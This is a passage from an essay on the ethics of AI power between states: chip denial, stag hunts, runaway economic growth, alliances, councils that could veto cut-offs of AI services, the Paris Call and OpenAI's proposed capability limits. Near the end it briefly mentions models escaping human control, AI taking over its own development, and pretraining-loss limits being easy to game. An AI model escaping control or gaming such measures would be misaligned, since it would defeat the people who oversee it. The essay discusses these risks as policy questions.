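A government may deny chips to a rival either to prevent the rival's dominance or to secure its own, so the policy alone doesn't show which it wants. Its response to a fair offer would be better evidence. Suppose China offered to let inspectors into its data centres and to limit the size of its largest models if the United States did the same. If the American government wanted only to prevent Chinese dominance, it would have strong reasons to accept, as long as the inspections worked. If it wanted dominance for itself, it would find a reason to refuse. Anthropic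 thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. That may be true, but a government that believes this can always postpone an agreement until its lead is even larger.

The limits on crisis partiality would apply even in a real emergency. The state could use only measures necessary to stop the rival. Any harm to other people, including those in countries that threatened nobody, would have to be proportionate to the danger. The state would have to give up its special powers when the danger passed.

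The last condition would be the hardest to keep. Amodei's 2024 proposal allowed for a temporary advantage, but in the scenario that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, the American lead is still growing and reinforcing itself. Like Scott, Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, which makes it hard to say when the emergency would end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that a project to build the first AGI might turn into a world government, and that it should therefore run under an arrangement with an explicit time limit. But nobody could make the holder of a decisive advantage respect a deadline, so the deadline would have to be enforceable before the advantage existed.

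### Races and stag hunts

The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think it is a mistake to see AI as a contest at all. They compare a race to the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They say this kind of contest arises over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI is nearly the reverse, because a company can refuse to serve users in another country, as OpenAI did with China, and one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

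They think AI is more like a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together is stable because neither would gain by leaving. Hunting rabbits separately is also stable, but worse for both. For the United States and China, the stag would include trade that benefits both and fewer accidents caused by overestimating the threat from each other.

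In a stag hunt, it makes sense to cooperate only if you are confident enough that your partner will too. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 3, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If you think your partner is 60 per cent likely to cooperate, the stag is worth only 2.4 to you on average, so the rabbit is the better choice. The stag is better only if you are more than 75 per cent sure of your partner. Babic and Wong recognise that cooperation requires trust, and they want international institutions for settling disputes. But a government that doesn't trust its rival could accept their description of the game and still refuse to cooperate.

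AI also differs from a decisive advantage in that two countries can run the same model but can't both be able to impose their will on everyone else. Babic and Wong give good reasons to think that both countries could gain from developing AI commercially and from avoiding dangerous mistakes, but they do much less to answer someone who believes that the other side wants supremacy.

### When restraint helps the worse power

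Defenders of a decisive advantage could accept most of these objections and still have a powerful answer. Suppose the decent state holds back out of respect for Peru's independence, and the rival wins. Peru then loses its independence anyway, to a government that jails its critics. Since the new rulers don't need human soldiers or police, Peruvians may never be able to remove them. The decent state would show Peruvians little respect if it left them in this position to keep its own conscience clear.

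This answer succeeds if the rival is about to win and the decent state can stop it only by winning first. Domination by the decent state would then be the lesser evil, and people in Peru could reasonably prefer it. The decent state would still have to limit its actions to what the danger required and give up its power afterwards.

The facts at the end of 2026 don't fit this description well. Chinese companies have good models, but Huawei produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and an analysis that Anthropic cites forecasts that this share will halve in 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies had kept up partly by copying American models and renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of 19 November now restricts such rentals. A rival in this position may be dangerous in many ways, but American dominance doesn't seem to be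 the only way to keep it from dominating the world.

A defender might object that by the time the danger is obvious, it will be too late. Sytsma's simulations give this some support. In them, a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later, and if AI is rapidly improving itself, acting late may hardly help. But the United States has the large lead in chips. If it's wise to act early against whoever might become dominant, other countries currently have more reason to worry about America than America has to worry about China.

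### Growing past everyone else

A state might also gain a decisive advantage without meaning to threaten anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could grow so rich that no combination of other countries could match it.

In the past, large and small economies could grow at the same percentage rate, so their relative sizes stayed the same. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. In the simplest version of its model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and its relative lead keeps widening.

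Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if the rest of the world traded freely and had the same technology, it would outgrow the United States. Forethought therefore thinks a country would first need more than half of world output. It notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (A share of 25 per cent can't grow eightfold, but if American output rose from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, the American share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

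A simpler calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose world output starts at 100, of which a leading state produces 25. The leading state's output grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world's grows by 3 per cent.

| Year | Leading state's output | Everyone else's output | Leading state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 52% |
| 10 | 345 | 101 | 77% |
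| 15 | 1,280 | 117 | 92% |

The leading state's share of total output passes half after a little under five years, because the ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year.

Growth of 30 per cent is at the high end of what people in the AI industry predict. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, uses it as the threshold for "explosive" growth in the world economy. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach or exceed that rate, while Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the leading state would need about ten years to pass half.

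The weakest assumption in the story is that everyone else keeps growing by only 3 per cent. Forethought regards the spread of technology as the most serious objection to its argument, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their systems might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* finds the objection less convincing, because leaks and spying happen at human speed and a country with rapidly improving AI might outpace them.

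### What each test says about growth

In the worked example, nobody has been attacked and everyone has become richer. Output outside the leading state has risen by a third in ten years. Blake and Nagel might see no injustice in this, as long as nobody's basic needs or rights were neglected.

Tan would look at the income gap between the leading state and the rest of the world. Suppose the state has 4 per cent of the world's population, and its average resident goes from having 8 times the income of the average person elsewhere to having 82 times as much in ten years. Children born elsewhere have done nothing to deserve this. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how poorer countries could fall further behind even if their delay in adopting AI stayed the same. It compares them to cyclists who are a few seconds apart at the top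 of a hill and, still a few seconds apart, end up much farther from each other as they speed downhill. In the post's central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

The leading state's conduct is harder to defend if it has deliberately kept its technology from spreading. Suppose that, without its restrictions, the rest of the world would have grown by 20 per cent a year. After ten years, everyone else's output would have been 464 instead of 101, and the leading state's share would have been 43 per cent instead of 77. The leading state's income would be the same in both cases. Its dominance would come entirely from making other people poorer than they would have been, even if it did so without using force. Tan's example of the village with the net would apply, and so would Appiah's concern for people in serious need,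 since many such people would have escaped poverty without the restrictions.

How the leading state gained its lead matters less under the domination test. After ten years, it could spend 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces, and everyone else would have to spend more than 10 per cent of theirs to match it. It could buy most of the world's chips, or offer any government a loan too large to refuse. This might still fall short of a decisive advantage, because other countries might have nuclear weapons, or be able to feed themselves and run their own AI. But they would have to rely more and more on the leading state's good will.

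A state does not seem to do wrong merely by growing. A company that becomes a monopoly by selling better products has usually done nothing illegal, but competition law may then forbid it to do things that its smaller competitors can do, such as selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Similarly, a state that became dominant by fair means could keep its wealth, or at least its fair share of it, but lose the right to use its position however it liked.

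### When the duties begin

The duties to share and to restrain power may begin at different times. For Tan, the duty to share begins as soon as the leading state has more than its fair share, which might be in the first year of rapid growth or long before. For Appiah, it would begin when people elsewhere lacked something they urgently needed and the leading state could easily provide it.

Another argument for sharing doesn't depend on either view. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, which covers a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, says that if you force someone to take a risk, it is only fair to give them part of any reward. If advanced AI might escape human control or start a war, people in Peru bear some of that risk from the day the leading state begins to build it. They would then have a claim to some of the gains even if they were already fairly well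 off.

It's harder to say when the leading state should start to accept limits on its power. If it takes five years to negotiate a treaty and set up the institutions to enforce it, negotiations would have to begin almost immediately, while the state's share of world output was still 25 per cent, for the limits to be in place when it passed half, the obvious threshold. If negotiations began only when it passed half, the treaty would take effect when its share was about 77 per cent, and by then it might be able to ignore other states.

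A government could fairly object that it shouldn't have to give up power because of a growth forecast that may be wrong. To address this, it could agree now to limits that would apply only if its share of the world's output or computing power passed a certain level. If the predicted growth never came, it would have given up nothing. A leading state that expects the growth might be reluctant to sign, but other countries would learn something about its plans from that reluctance.

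The leading state should be most careful about steps that nobody could later undo. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with most of the world's output might use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's resources. If its growth on earth later slowed, other countries could catch up with its technology but never with its share of the sun's energy. Even if it claimed resources only in proportion to its share of world output, it would make the advantage from a ten-year boom permanent. A treaty on who may claim those resources would require countries to give up very little today, because none can yet use them on a large scale.

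## How a leading state can put its power under others' control

A treaty on the solar system would bind the leading state before it had much to lose by signing. The state could also accept limits on power it already has. On Pettit's account, it could keep its laboratories and most of its lead without dominating anyone, provided the people subject to its power gained real control over how it used that power. It is hard to get a strong state to keep to such limits. The applications below are again inferences, except where a proposal is itself about AI.

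### Alliances that bind the strongest member

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each led an alliance in which it was far stronger than the other members. The Warsaw Pact treaty of 1955 promised respect for its members' independence and no interference in their internal affairs. On 1 November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the pact, and three days later Soviet tanks moved into Budapest. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told allied troops to go, the American government objected but moved its bases out of France.

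The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a leader might accept this kind of restraint. The winner of a major war has more power than it is likely to have later, and forcing other states to comply takes a lot of resources. It can offer weaker states a bargain instead. They join an order that suits the leader, and in return it commits itself to rules and gives them a say, so they have less reason to fear it will dominate or abandon them. The leader gives up some gains now for an order that should still serve it after its power declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making such bargains, because their allies can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

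An alliance of this kind discourages a leader from misusing its power, because a leader that bullies one member may lose the cooperation of all of them. Ikenberry's argument depends heavily on the leader expecting to decline. A government whose AI models are only three months ahead has good reason to want such an alliance, but a government that expects AI to make its economy outgrow everyone else's has much less reason to join.

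Alliances can also fail by covering too little. In 1956, the United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw from Suez. Britain was a close ally, but NATO's rules did not cover emergency loans. An AI alliance that guaranteed its members access to models could have the same gap if the leader kept sole control of chip licences.

The leading state's own government may also change its mind. In 2023 the US Congress barred the president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. That makes a sudden exit harder, but a president could keep the US in the alliance and still refuse to help its allies.

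### Two keys to the switch

A more direct method is to require other countries' agreement before the leading state cuts anyone off. This matters most for cloud services and closed models, which a supplier can shut off within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. A refusal to sell more chips takes effect slowly, because the chips a country already has will keep working unless they need regular permission from the manufacturer.

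Suppose any suspension needs five votes on a council of seven. The leading state appoints two members, its customers appoint three, and the other two are neutral. The inland state, which buys all its AI services from one supplier in the leading state, appoints one of the customers' members. To cut it off, the leading state would need at least one neutral member's vote, because even with both the other customers' members it would have only four. The inland state's finance minister could then propose a tax on foreign software without first wondering how a foreign trade minister would react.

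The leading state might still win the vote. If it persuaded both neutral members that there was a security risk, it would need only one more vote, which it could get by offering another customer cheap chips. There may also be real emergencies, such as a customer using the service to attack its neighbours' hospitals, and a council that took a month to meet would be too slow to help. The leading state could therefore have the power to suspend a service alone for, say, three days, after which the service would resume unless the council had agreed to extend the suspension. This power would need a limit on repeated use, because otherwise the state could declare a new emergency each time a suspension ended.

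None of this helps if the leading state ignores the council, but a deposit would give it a reason not to. Losing the service would cost the inland state $3.6 billion, and the tax it was under pressure to drop was worth $1 billion. If the leading state had placed $2.7 billion with a bank outside its own territory, payable to the inland state after any unauthorised cut-off, the inland state's net loss would fall to $900 million. That is less than the tax was worth, so it could afford to refuse. The leading state would lose $2.7 billion by carrying out its threat. But money is a poor substitute for a working intensive care unit, and a leader that had become rich enough would hardly notice the loss. A deposit would also do nothing about a leading state's ability to break into power grids, because it could do that secretly without a council vote.

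### Gifts and entitlements

Many proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would help a leading state do better on the fair share test. They would help it do better on the domination test only if recipients are entitled to the benefits, meaning that they can claim them without asking a favour and that someone other than the state decides disputes. Otherwise the benefits are gifts that the state can withdraw.

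The share of AI's benefits in Amodei's 2024 proposal is closer to a gift than an entitlement, since a government could presumably lose it if it stopped supporting the democratic coalition's strategy. In the coalition he described in June 2026, whether a member was entitled to chips would depend on who decided that the country had met the standards for joining. An independent panel applying published standards could protect a small member that voted against the strongest member on another issue, but the strongest member could not be trusted to do so.

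Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding in AGI companies is closer to an entitlement. A shareholder in Lima ordinarily wouldn't need the US government's approval to receive a dividend. But people with no savings can't buy shares, small shareholders have almost no control, and the company's home government could freeze foreigners' holdings. Dividends also wouldn't restore a hospital's access to AI if it were cut off.

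The international reserve of nuclear fuel is a better model for that problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that meets the agency's conditions can buy from the reserve at the market price if its usual supply fails for political reasons. An international body could own a computing centre in a neutral country in the same way, with downloadable AI models already installed. Suppose ten countries shared the cost, and the leading state was unlikely to cut off more than two of them at once. The centre would then need only enough capacity for two countries, and each of the ten would pay about a fifth of what its own reserve would cost.

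The centre could not cope if the leader cut off all ten at once. Chips also go out of date much faster than uranium, so the centre would regularly need new ones, probably under licence from the leader, the state it was meant to protect people from.

An entitlement could also cover scarce services such as security audits. A treaty might set the point at which the leader has to share them, much as Fair Priority for Residents does for vaccines, and have someone other than the leader measure whether that point has been reached. The leader then could not reconsider once the emergency at home had passed.

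### Citizens who won't look away

Treaties and deposits need a government willing to create them and keep to them. Erez and Laborde, in *Cosmopolitan Patriotism as a Civic Ideal*, ask what sort of citizen would press for this. They imagine Selma, who is proud of her country's achievements, ashamed of its crimes, and works to put them right. Her compatriots Tony and Meera will do little to restrain the country. Tony identifies with it as strongly as Selma does, but ignores or explains away its wrongs. Meera sees the wrongs clearly, but is so disgusted that she wants nothing more to do with the country.

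Erez and Laborde think Tan's moderate cosmopolitanism has trouble producing people like Selma. If love of country is merely permitted, like love of a football team, it is compatible with global justice but gives nobody a special reason to answer for what the country does. A Francophile can adore France without feeling responsible for French policy. This seems right about motives but a little unfair to Tan, who was mainly asking what loyalty permits. Miller's nationalism does make people feel responsible, but psychologists have found that people who identify strongly with a group also tend to look for ways to deny that it has done wrong.

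Selma is loyal to the freedom that her country's institutions are supposed to protect. She has two main reasons to object when her state dominates foreigners. The state acts in her name, so she shares responsibility for what it does. It may also turn the same methods on its own citizens. Erez and Laborde give the example of surveillance that a government first uses on foreigners and later on its critics at home. An AI system that can identify dissidents from their messages in another country would need little change to do the same in Selma's.

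The second reason is less reliable than the first. Erez and Laborde quote the philosopher Shmuel Nili, who says we can easily imagine a society whose laws perpetuate slavery abroad with no discernible effect at home. They reply with historical examples, such as long military occupations that militarised the occupying country. They claim only that their version of patriotism reduces the conflict with cosmopolitan duties, not that it removes it. A leading state's voters may well gain from cheap minerals and obedient neighbours for decades before they suffer any harm at home.

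Even a country full of Selmas would not give outsiders control. The inland state's hospitals would depend on the conscience of foreign voters instead of a foreign minister's, which is safer but still leaves them dependent. Selma could do more for them by campaigning for a law that let a foreign hospital go to court before its service stopped. A later legislature could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, where Selma could object. She can't object to a secret list of flaws in a neighbour's power grid, so she also needs officials and engineers who are free to report such things.

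### Three aims that conflict

These measures may be hard to combine. Ronzoni (2017) argues in *Republicanism and Global Institutions* that global institutions designed to prevent domination have three aims that are in tension: to avoid concentrating too much power, to bring informal inequalities of power under institutional control, and to encourage active, vigilant citizens.

Suppose an international agency had to approve every suspension of AI services. To make a leading state obey, it would need leverage, perhaps control of a large reserve of the world's chips. But then the agency could itself cut off a city's AI services, and any government that wanted to control the agency would be tempted to target its staff. If the agency had no such leverage, the leading state's informal power would remain uncontrolled.

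Splitting the work among several bodies would make each less dangerous. One could inspect data centres, another could hear appeals, and a third could run the reserve. But few citizens would know which one had failed a hospital, and Selma would have trouble deciding whom to write to. Inspectors would also have good reason to keep security flaws secret, but vigilant citizens need to know what the inspectors are doing.

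The conflict eases if the agency can forbid a cut-off but can't order one. It then has little power to abuse, though it could still protect a customer that deserves to lose its service. This wouldn't settle how to allocate scarce chips, since someone has to decide which countries get them.

Erez and Laborde help answer the question of how much a global institution should do. They want the global order to secure "basic non-domination", which includes human rights, subsistence and a reduction of inequalities that support domination. Each people would decide the rest for itself. An agency limited to this task would guarantee the inland state's hospitals a reliable supply, but would have no say over whether its schools used AI tutors. Tan would probably find this too modest, because some inequalities that he considers unjust don't give anyone power over anyone else.

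### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups also signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

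*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. The United States, which has the most power to cut other countries off from AI, has therefore not committed to it. The American companies that signed would still have to obey an export order like the one Anthropic received in June.

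The declaration opens by calling for AI that is "widely available to all", but no later clause gives anyone a right to it. The companies promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They are also to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those authorities will often be American, so a patient in Freetown would depend on rules her own government did not help write.

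The companies also promise to maintain mechanisms for shutting their models down. These could be vital if a model escaped human control. But a more reliable off switch in California could also be used to cut off a foreign hospital that relies on the model. The declaration doesn't require any warning or hearing for customers.

Some clauses could lead to more. The signatories want rapid alerts about serious incidents, and evaluation methods that countries in different regions can use. Sierra Leone might then learn sooner that a system was dangerous, which would help it decide when to switch to another. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would help people like Selma find out what their own side is doing. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. If they pass such laws, foreigners could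 be able to enforce them. At present, foreigners have been promised information but have no control over whether they are cut off.

### Limits on capability

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

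The title doesn't specify which people would remain in control. If the American government had perfect control over a model and used it to coerce Peru, humans would still be in charge and the model might never have exceeded the limit. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But a limit on how clever one model may be does little to restrict how many copies a state can run, and the United States leads by much more in computing capacity than in models.

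A limit could still help outsiders indirectly. If the leading companies had to stop at some level for a year, a competitor three months behind could catch up in three months, and its customers would have a better alternative. This would happen only if the leaders complied.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. A company could therefore make its models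 much more powerful while staying within the limit, and foreign governments that had only the loss figures would not know.

They would have little say even if the measure were perfect. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the limits individually and commit not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Each company would apparently also judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

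Outside inspectors would make such promises easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. How much outsiders can check also depends on what the inspectors are allowed to publish. In an earlier assessment, the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there had been redactions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but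 readers abroad had to take much of the assessment on trust.

Amodei also wants legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among his principles audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A company could abandon a voluntary commitment much more easily than an American law of this kind. Such a law would restrain the American government less, because the government could amend it or exempt its own projects.

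Foreigners would have some control if their governments could appoint a few of the evaluators and vote on a council whose consent any company needed before passing a limit. A leading state with good reason to fear a rival might refuse to give outsiders a veto over its most important technology. It could start by giving them a veto over any decision to cut off hospitals' access to its AI. It would give up very little by doing so, unless it meant to use the threat of a cut-off.
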